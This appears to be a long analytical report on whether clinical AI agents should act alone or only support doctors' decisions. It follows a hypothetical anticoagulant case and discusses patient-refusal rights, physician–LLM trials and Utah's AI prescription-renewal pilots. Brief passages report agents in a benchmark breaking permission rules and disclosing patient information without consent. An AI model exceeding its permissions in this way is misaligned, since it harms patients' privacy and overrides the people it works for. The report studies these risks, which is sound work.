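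This kind of control works because glucose readings arrive every few minutes, so the software can correct a small dosing error quickly. It could also suit blood pressure treatment for a patient who takes readings at home. It would not work well for Mrs. Lind's anticoagulant, because no sensor shows whether the drug has prevented a stroke, and the first sign of a wrong decision might be another bleed.

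### What patients can control

Mrs. Lind can refuse the anticoagulant whoever proposes it, but it is less clear whether she can refuse to let an AI plan her treatment. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have this right, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes their weak and strong versions of it. The weak version lets patients refuse diagnosis or treatment planning done entirely by AI, while the strong version lets them refuse any involvement of AI in either. Mrs. Lind could use the weak right to insist that her doctor make the plan. With the strong right, she could also stop the agent from gathering test results for her doctor to use in it.

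Ploug and Holm support the weak right with arguments about autonomy and discrimination. For the strong right, they rely on patients' rational concerns about society, such as the fear that doctors will lose their skills or that AI will monopolise diagnosis. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts a right to refuse but rejects the argument from concerns about society, because it would require someone to judge each patient's ideology or religion. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) calls the strong right "implausibly broad and overly demanding".

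The objection to the strong right is convincing where AI is part of a hospital's basic software, because a hospital could hardly run a second laboratory for patients who object. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* takes the more workable position that the case for refusal is strongest when AI threatens privacy, human oversight or fair treatment, and weaker when the hospital would need parallel staff and systems. Mrs. Lind's doctor could plan her anticoagulation without the agent using few extra resources, so asking for that would be reasonable.

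The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. But according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly recognises a patient's right to refuse automated medical decision-making.

Patients can also contest a decision without refusing AI altogether. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that a right to disagree is empty unless patients have the information they need to object effectively. This includes information about the data an AI system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how work was divided between the system and health professionals. Their full list has 13 items, including the alternatives and what would lead to a reconsideration. They do not expect doctors to recite the whole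 list to everyone, but they think doctors should always tell patients when they have used AI advice.

This approach would help Mrs. Lind more than a right to refuse would, because she could correct the agent's assumptions about her. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that focus group participants wanted to be able to correct an AI's recommendations as well as opt out.

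Ploug and Holm later proposed a further right in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023). They point out that patients who refuse AI lose its benefits and do nothing to correct its errors. A second opinion avoids both problems, and they think another AI could provide it. The second AI would have to be independent of the first, since the same system would probably repeat its mistake on the same data.

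A second system could work well for catching a missed tumour on a scan, but in Mrs. Lind's case it would read the same record, find no reason for the pause and perhaps recommend the same restart. The agreement between the two systems might even make the mistake look more credible. She needs a second opinion from someone who will talk to her and her doctor.

### The Dora telephone agent and the cost of control

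Close control takes staff time, which is often what a hospital hopes to save by using an agent. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) examines this conflict in Dora, a voice agent that phones NHS patients for routine checks, such as after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. In a review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of them (60%) no longer needed an appointment.

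A patient can end the call by hanging up. Clinicians have a say at the start, when the hospital agrees on a procedure and chooses the patients, but they lose much of their control once Dora has the list of patients. Dora can call 80 patients at once. If each call lasted ten minutes, a clinician would need more than 13 hours to listen to them all.

Doctors can supervise a smaller service more closely. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chat agent from the French company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. The number of patients Mo can serve therefore depends on how many doctors are available.

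A hospital could also compromise by having Dora call patients in batches of ten. The 80 calls would then take 80 minutes instead of ten, but staff who noticed a fault in the first batch could stop it from reaching the other 70 patients.

For some types of call, a clinician reviews all the outcomes afterwards. This is reasonable if the call changes no treatment and the review follows quickly. Reviewing only the patients Dora flags would be riskier. In a study of cataract follow-up, Dora had a sensitivity of 94% compared with an eye specialist, so it missed about 6% of the patients the specialist would have flagged. Clinicians can find those patients only if they also check some of the calls that raised no concern.

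Kaas and colleagues warn that frontline clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for harm from a system they had little power to control. Individual clinicians generally have no say in whether their hospital uses Dora. The study's findings are preliminary, and three of its six authors work for Ufonia, which makes Dora, but the warning is sound. If a hospital gives up live supervision to reach more patients, it should accept responsibility for errors that its clinicians had no chance to stop.

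## The argument for decision support over independent execution

Dinc and Ardic move straight from the risk that plans will conflict with intent or preferences to a design in which agents only support decisions. Several steps are missing in between. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A good plan depends on what the clinician intends and what the patient prefers.
2. Agents often lack this information or give it the wrong weight.
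3. Some wrong steps cannot be undone.
4. A clinician who reviews a plan before it takes effect will catch enough of the mismatches.
5. Someone answerable must own the decision.

The agent should therefore propose, and a person should decide.

Doctors' organisations defend this conclusion. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He is appealing to people's intuitions about machines, which change. The numbered argument is stronger because each of its premises can be tested.

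The first three premises show that an agent acting alone will sometimes harm patients, but not that review would prevent the harm. If Mrs. Lind's doctor signs the order to restart her anticoagulant without reading it, Mrs. Lind still gets the same tablet, a few hours later. The argument therefore depends mainly on how well the clinician reviews the agent's proposals.

### What the agent doesn't know and can't undo

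Some steps in a plan depend more on intent and preference than others. If a laboratory spoils Mrs. Lind's blood sample, an agent can book another without knowing much about her values. Once the specialist has said that restarting the drug and staying off it are both reasonable, the choice depends almost entirely on her values. In Mitchell (2025), *Better Together*, Adam Rodman, a physician who studies AI in clinical reasoning, similarly distinguishes diagnosis, which often has one right answer, from management (the choice of tests and treatments), which "may have no right answer". The first premise is therefore much stronger for treatment than for diagnosis, but researchers have mostly tested doctors and AI on diagnosis.

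The evidence that agents lack or misweigh this information is fairly good, though it comes mostly from simulations. The models in Basu's experiment acknowledged patients' values but barely changed their answers, and more than a quarter of the successful runs in BABA-Bench broke a rule about permission or evidence. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) warn that highly autonomous agents pursuing a goal might carry out tasks that go against patients' welfare and autonomy or health professionals' ethos, but they do not measure this risk. Better models will probably weigh stated preferences better, but they still won't find a reason that nobody wrote down unless they ask for it.

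Some steps are irreversible. Ranisch and Salloch add that errors compound when agents pass work to one another, so a step that was easy to cancel at noon may have set off several others by evening. But waiting can also do permanent harm, so irreversibility favours review only where a wrong step is more dangerous than a delay. Mrs. Lind, for example, could have a disabling stroke while a good draft waits for review.

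### Do doctors make good use of AI advice?

The best-known trial is now dated, but it shaped the debate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

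The physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it scored 92% working alone. Their median diagnostic score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

It is unclear why the physicians gained so little from the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists proposed explanations, including clumsy prompting and doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but notes that the trial tested none of them. The comparison also somewhat favored the model, because the researchers had refined the prompt it used when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own.

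The group's next trial had better results. For *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five cases about tests and treatment, half with GPT-4 and half without. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. Mitchell reports that 3.7% of the assisted answers could have caused mild or moderate harm, compared with 5.3% of the unassisted answers, and that the potential for severe harm was nearly the same in both groups.

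Rodman wanted to know whether the chatbot improved the physicians' reasoning or merely made them slow down. The trial does not show which, because the physicians who used it took two extra minutes. GPT-4 alone also scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so the trial provides no evidence that they added anything to its answers.

By 2025 the question had shifted to how doctors and AI should work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) customised GPT-4 to work alongside clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI could then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticise both views. Of 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's assessment first, and 43 committed to their own answers before seeing it.

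Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The 75% comes from the first answers of the clinicians who later consulted the AI, so part of their seven-point gain may reflect a second look at the case. Even so, most of the gap that the 2024 trial found between doctors with AI and AI alone had closed in this study, which used the same cases and scoring, so the design of the collaboration seems to matter a good deal.

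Among the clinicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). This matters for sign-off because advice that helps on average still leads some doctors to abandon good decisions.

Seeing the clinician's diagnoses also influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who tells an agent "I assume we're restarting her anticoagulant" and then reads a plan to restart it may mistake a repetition of their own assumption for an independent opinion.

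### What happens when the advice is wrong

Under sign-off, the agent always drafts a plan before the clinician reviews it. This works well if the draft is right, but review is meant to catch errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

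Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. This average understates the effect of the errors because half of the flawed group's cases came with sound advice. If that advice helped both groups equally, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

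The trial was small, and an error rate of one in two is far higher than a hospital would tolerate. A lower rate might make matters worse, since people check less when a system is nearly always right. A nurse in a 2026 interview study warned of people who "stop questioning the system because it usually works".

Better warnings improved physicians' scores in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three different language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light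 can flag a medical error that other models detect. It would probably show green for Mrs. Lind's restart, because all three models would rely on the same record, which doesn't include the phone call.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its findings too little weight. The hard part of review is knowing which outputs to distrust, and telling reviewers to be more or less sceptical in general won't teach them that. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human reviewers are not always effective and consistent.

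Nearly all of these results come from written cases. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes one of the first randomised trials in real care. The trial found that an AI tool was safe and improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. This is encouraging evidence that clinicians can use AI advice, but it leaves open how much patients benefited from the better decisions.

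### Clinical errors and conflicts with wishes

Mrs. Lind's doctor only needs to remember pausing the drug to stop the restart, even if the agent is the better diagnostician. None of the trials above measured this ability. They compared how well doctors and models reasoned from the same written case, which included the relevant facts.

The management trial comes closest to addressing patient preferences, since its definition of management reasoning includes balancing tests and treatments against them. But its cases were hypothetical, so a physician could earn marks for a sensible answer without an actual patient there to say the plan was wrong for them.

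Suppose, for illustration, that an agent drafts 100 plans. Ten contain a clinical error, and another ten are clinically sound but conflict with something the doctor or patient knows but that is missing from the record. The reviewing doctor corrects three of the clinical errors but spoils five of the 80 good plans. In a trial that scored only clinical accuracy, review would appear to do more harm than good. If the doctor also catches six of the ten conflicts, review improves nine plans and spoils five. Whether review is worthwhile then depends on how serious each change is and on the share of conflicts that doctors catch, and there is no good estimate of that share.

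Doctors should catch conflicts with their own intent more easily than clinical errors, because recognising a decision they made yesterday is easier than spotting a subtle flaw in someone else's diagnosis. The physicians who edited guardrailed AMIE's work made it worse more often than they improved it, but they had no earlier decisions of their own to recognise. Mrs. Lind's own doctor may still overlook the restart if it is the fourteenth of twenty drafts to review.

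Conflicts with a patient's preferences are harder for a reviewing clinician to catch, because somebody must first have found out what the patient prefers. If the doctor hasn't asked Mrs. Lind how she weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, the doctor may unknowingly approve a plan that conflicts with her preferences.

A trial could test the fourth premise directly. Researchers could draft plans for doctors' current patients in a sealed-off copy of the EHR and plant conflicts in some of them, such as a drug the doctor had paused or a scan the patient had declined. They would then count how many of the plans with conflicts the doctors signed, and compare the results for each patient's own doctor with those for a colleague on call. Until someone runs such a trial, the premise is plausible for intent, doubtful for preferences, and only partly supported for clinical errors.

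### Who answers for the decision

If an agent restarts Mrs. Lind's drug and she bleeds, someone who could have decided otherwise owes her an explanation. An agent cannot lose a licence or pay compensation. The fifth premise therefore seems obvious, but it doesn't establish who should answer for the harm or whether that person must approve every step.

In a 2024 article, Tom Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb the blame when an AI's recommendation turns out badly. The clinician's role shrinks to a quick check that the recommendation looks sensible, yet the law still holds the clinician responsible for the result, even though they neither understood nor controlled how the AI reached it. This resembles the "moral crumple zone" that Kaas and colleagues feared for staff working with the Dora telephone agent. But Lawton and colleagues were writing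 about ordinary decision support, in which a clinician formally decides, so the arrangement that the argument recommends can itself produce the problem.

Their second complaint, which matters even more here, was that a clinician who spends the day checking recommendations has less time to discuss with patients what they want, which is the part of the work clinicians do best. Badly designed review would then use up the time in which a doctor might have learned Mrs. Lind's preference.

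For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants expected to hand actions over to agents but keep the responsibility. One physician said, "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible." A nurse said that patients harmed by an AI would complain to the staff.

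Many also doubted that agents would save as much work as promised, because someone would have to check what the agents had done. Mache and colleagues call this "second-order workload". One nurse expected never to be fully finished, since the agent would keep running in the background after the shift. Staff already expect to be held responsible for more than they will control. These expectations come from 25 volunteers, most of whom were imagining systems they had not used, so they can't show how responsibility will actually be divided.

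It is fair to hold doctors responsible for a plan only if they have control over it. A doctor who has two minutes to review a plan, a clear summary and the power to change it can reasonably take responsibility for it. When a doctor has forty drafts to review and a discharge target to meet, the signature mostly protects the hospital and the developer. The fifth premise therefore justifies decision support only if the reviewer has a real chance to disagree.

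When a hospital writes a standing order that lets nurses give flu vaccines without calling a doctor each time, someone accountable has made the decision in advance for a whole class of patients. A hospital could take responsibility for some of an agent's actions in the same way.

### Might the doctor make things worse?

The most direct challenge to the argument is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026. In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla reject the view that AI should only assist. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and that adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make care worse.

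Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) presents evidence for independent execution. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI on their own. When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI by itself. The essay suggests that this is partly because people, especially experts, distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. It also suggests that doctors who rely on AI lose skill, as studies of endoscopists have begun to show, so they may become worse at reviewing an agent's work as the agent improves.

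*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available trials and found that clinicians using AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of common acute complaints in which physicians and an AI tool gave differing advice in 199 cases. In 111 of these, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful, and the worse one came from the physician 64% of the time. Based on these figures, doctors should be less confident than they usually are when they overrule an AI on a medical question.

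Some of the essay's comparisons are weaker than they sound. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for physicians, but the physicians saw only 302 of the cases. Microsoft's diagnostic system did about four times as well as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote it, also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

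None of that refutes the central finding about human-AI pairs, which should be accepted for the tasks researchers have studied. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the finding contradicts what people in the field call the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person with a computer will outperform either alone.

But those tasks mostly have a known right answer, and both parties usually work from the same information. The essay draws a comparison with chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and programs. In chess, the whole board is visible and everyone agrees what winning means. Mrs. Lind's agent has no access to the phone call to the specialist, and nobody has told it whether she would consider it a good outcome to avoid a stroke but have another bleed.

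Goh and colleagues similarly warned against reading GPT-4's good performance alone in their own trial as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight, because human clinicians had already selected and summarised the cases. MIRA's later success at questioning simulated patients has weakened that objection for taking a history, but not for facts that only a colleague knows.

The essay should still change what reviewers do. If an agent diagnoses better than the doctor, the doctor should check whether the agent lacks a fact and whether the plan serves the agreed aim, rather than redo the diagnosis and overrule the agent on a hunch. Rajpurkar has proposed dividing scans so that AI handles the cases it is confident about and clinicians take the rest. That division would fail for Mrs. Lind, because the agent may be entirely confident that patients with her stroke score benefit from the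 drug.

Showing the doctor the whole plan before the agent acts gives the doctor a chance to notice a question the agent missed. A better argument for independent execution is that the agent could ask the doctor whether the pause was deliberate, ask Mrs. Lind what she wants, and then act without waiting for a signature. If both answer knowing the relevant facts, they have already made the decision and further approval adds little, but the agent has to know what to ask.

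### Delay, access and doctors who guess wrong

Review takes time, and patients can suffer while they wait. The *JAMA* essay cites a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those who relied on their doctors. Six more weeks of poorly controlled blood sugar is a real harm, and across a health system it would affect many people.

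The example supports autonomy more strongly than most would, because frequent glucose readings quickly reveal a wrong dose. It also compares an AI with ordinary care, in which patients may wait weeks between contacts with a clinic, rather than with an AI whose drafts a doctor approves the same day. However, approving 200 drafts at two minutes each would take a doctor six hours and 40 minutes, close to a full working day.

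Access to doctors is the harder problem. The *JAMA* essay quotes Robert Wachter's prediction that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", while people who can get an AI-aided physician will see one. For someone who cannot see a doctor for months, the alternative to an unreviewed agent may be no care at all, and the five premises do not show that no care is better. They do support keeping a person in charge, and that person can sometimes be the patient. An agent could explain to a man with high blood pressure what his readings mean, propose a change in diet or a clinic visit, and leave the choice to him.

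Clinicians also misjudge patients' preferences, as the breast cancer survey that Mulley and colleagues cited showed, so a doctor's guess is a weak safeguard against an agent's. Agents do not obviously do better, since the models that Mishra and colleagues tested seldom tried to find out what the patient wanted. The sensible response is to ask the patient, and an agent with time to spare could help prepare for that conversation. "A person should decide" is therefore too vague a rule. For a preference-sensitive decision, a clinician's signature isn't enough if the patient has never heard of the plan, even if the clinician read every line.

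The argument for decision support is much weaker for minor steps than for major ones. A reminder about Mrs. Lind's follow-up appointment hardly depends on her values, a second message can correct it, and a doctor who has to approve it has less attention left for the anticoagulant. Similarly, the staff whom Mache and colleagues interviewed were fairly comfortable delegating scheduling, documentation and coordination, but much less comfortable delegating tasks that involved uncertainty, risk or professional judgement.

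But paperwork can also cause harm. The agents in BABA-Bench did administrative work, and some of them disclosed information that patients had not agreed to share. Sending an appointment reminder to Mrs. Lind's own phone is safe to delegate, but a reminder sent to her son that names the clinic could reveal an illness she has chosen not to tell him about.

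## Where agents may act alone, and under what rules

Regulators already let software take a few clinical steps without a clinician's approval. These steps are similar to one another and quite unlike restarting Mrs. Lind's anticoagulant.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, but many miss them. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it advises another screening in 12 months.

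Michael Abràmoff, whose company developed the system, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Of the 819 whose results they could analyse, about 24% had more than mild disease. The software caught 87.2% of these cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. In 1,000 such patients, it would miss about 31 cases and send about 71 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

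A needless referral means an extra visit for the patient. Next year's screening may catch a missed case, though the eye could get worse in the meantime. The FDA limited the system to adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinal disease, and warned against using it for people with symptoms such as blurred vision. The result also depends little on what the patient values. Nearly everyone who agrees to the test wants to know the answer, and the patient still decides with the specialist whether to have treatment.

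ChestLink, which gained European approval in 2022, has a similarly narrow use. It reports on chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal and leaves the others to a radiologist. Automated insulin delivery goes further because it changes treatment, but it works towards a target the user has set, and a sensor soon shows the effect of a wrong dose.

Each of the three systems does one narrow task for a well-defined group of patients, and people can usually correct its errors. None of them requires much information about a patient's wishes beyond what the patient has already chosen. Renewing a prescription can conflict with a decision to stop the drug, even though the task looks similar.

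### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created an AI policy office in 2024 that can suspend state rules for a company while it tests a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to use its chatbot to renew prescriptions, which normally only a licensed professional can do. The parties signed in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

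A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription and pharmacy fill records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. It can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a dose.

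The software must also pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

About 190 drugs are eligible, from antihistamines to antidepressants. The list excludes injections and controlled substances (drugs the law specially restricts, often because they can be addictive). It includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two anticoagulants that Mrs. Lind might have taken. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors usually check with regular blood tests.

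Under the original agreement's three phases, doctors would approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would reveal little about how the software handles anticoagulants.

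Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still approving every renewal in advance seven months after the launch. So far, Utah has mostly tested AI renewals with physician sign-off, and independent execution is the next stage.

### What the first results measure

Doctronic's figures for the first five months come from its own doctors. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information first, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

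The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed a request only when the first had not approved the renewal, so the second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. For every 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would approve about 655 of these and the second about 43 more, leaving about 22 that neither would approve.

The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of these refusals and thought 31% were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but the company should first check whether any of those patients had a doctor who meant to stop the drug. A reviewer who sees only the chatbot's notes might call the refusal overly cautious without knowing what the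 doctor intended.

All of these figures have the same limitation. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so their agreement cannot show whether the original prescriber still wanted the patient to take the drug.

The state's own evidence is also limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slide presentation to the medical board, reports that an independent evaluation has begun.

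### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. It objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also argued that every refill requires a new decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

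The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. They invited the board to help examine the results, and the two have since formed a joint working group.

The reply addressed the board's worry about the first phase but not about the later ones, when the checks become lighter. The board described refills as they should be done, but in its May memorandum the state points out that in ordinary practice a covering doctor often clears a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The state also concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face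 to face and past records matter most in long-term illness.

The state's best argument is access. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed, and another that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But some patients stop a drug because they dislike its effects. An easier renewal would not help these patients, who need to discuss alternatives.

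### How a pilot would learn that a drug should stop

These pilots are safer than an agent that renews drugs unprompted, because a patient who wants to stop a drug can choose not to ask for a renewal. A doctor's plan to stop or change a drug is harder to detect. Surescripts can show a new dose, but according to the state's memorandum, a drug may still look active in pharmacy data after a doctor has stopped it.

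Suppose a doctor in Utah stops a woman's amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, because she has been fainting. A month later she finds the old bottle and asks Doctronic to renew it. She reports no side effects, because she is no longer taking the drug. Surescripts shows no newer prescription, and the gap since her last fill looks like forgetfulness. Unless she mentions her doctor's decision, the software could renew the drug her doctor stopped.

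The agreement lists eight topics for the chatbot to cover, but they don't include whether a doctor has told the patient to stop the drug. Adding that question would be an easy improvement, but some patients will not remember the instruction, since the eligible drugs include donepezil and memantine, which people take for Alzheimer's disease.

When asked how refills will stay in line with the prescriber's intent, the state lists general safeguards: no controlled substances, a limit on refills before the patient must see a clinician, and the escalation rules. These limit how long a mistake can last, but none involves asking the prescriber. The service already collects the prescriber's details when it verifies a prescription, so it could notify the prescriber of every renewal and include a simple way to cancel it.

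The May memorandum recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their medical records or take a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline both. The office decided not to make this compulsory because that would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. That is a fair reason to exempt those patients, who are also less likely to have a doctor's plan for the software to contradict, but a weaker reason to make record sharing optional for everyone else.

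The memorandum also proposed extra checks for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding. Before each refill, the chatbot would ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also need recent blood results and regular visits to a doctor. If Mrs. Lind asked for apixaban and mentioned her stomach bleed, these questions should stop an automatic renewal. But the doctor who took over would not know that the specialist's reply was pending unless Mrs. Lind told them.

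### Psychiatric drugs and the October 2026 expansion

Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, covers maintenance psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. The software must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, its decisions must match doctors' decisions on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If Legion's standard counts only the first reviewer's opinion, Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of it.

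In the autumn of 2026 the state went beyond renewals. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams to adults, using photographs of the face and structured clinical information. The software can choose only from treatments that people have approved beforehand. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the software would prescribe on its own and a doctor would review the cases daily. After that, a doctor would check a weekly sample.

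The state describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent doctors must approve each prescription. It also excludes patients who have severe acne or are pregnant or breastfeeding. A serious adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and would put every prescription back under a doctor's review.

The same expansion included August AI, which would also handle refills, and Expect Fitness, which would design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had started by early October.

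| Pilot | What the software may do | How a wish to stop could reach it | How a doctor's change of plan could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | The patient does not ask for more, or tells the chatbot | A newer prescription in Surescripts, a shared record, or the patient |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | The patient does not ask for more, or asks for a clinician | The prescription check or the patient |
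| Nolla Health | Start and renew acne creams | The patient stops using the cream | Mainly the patient |
| Expect Fitness | Plan pelvic floor exercises | The patient stops exercising | Mainly the patient |

In deciding whether an agent may act alone, how much can go wrong and how soon someone would notice matter more than whether the prescription is new. A first prescription for an acne cream is a better candidate for independent execution than a renewal of apixaban. Most of the cream's side effects, such as dry skin, are visible to the patient, who can stop using it at once. A missed message from another doctor would also rarely do serious harm.

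### When US law exempts decision support

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's notes or a guideline. It must support or advise a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

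The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The revised guidance recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, logic and evidence in plain language, and it treats urgent decisions as a problem because the clinician may have no time to review anything. The FDA also no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

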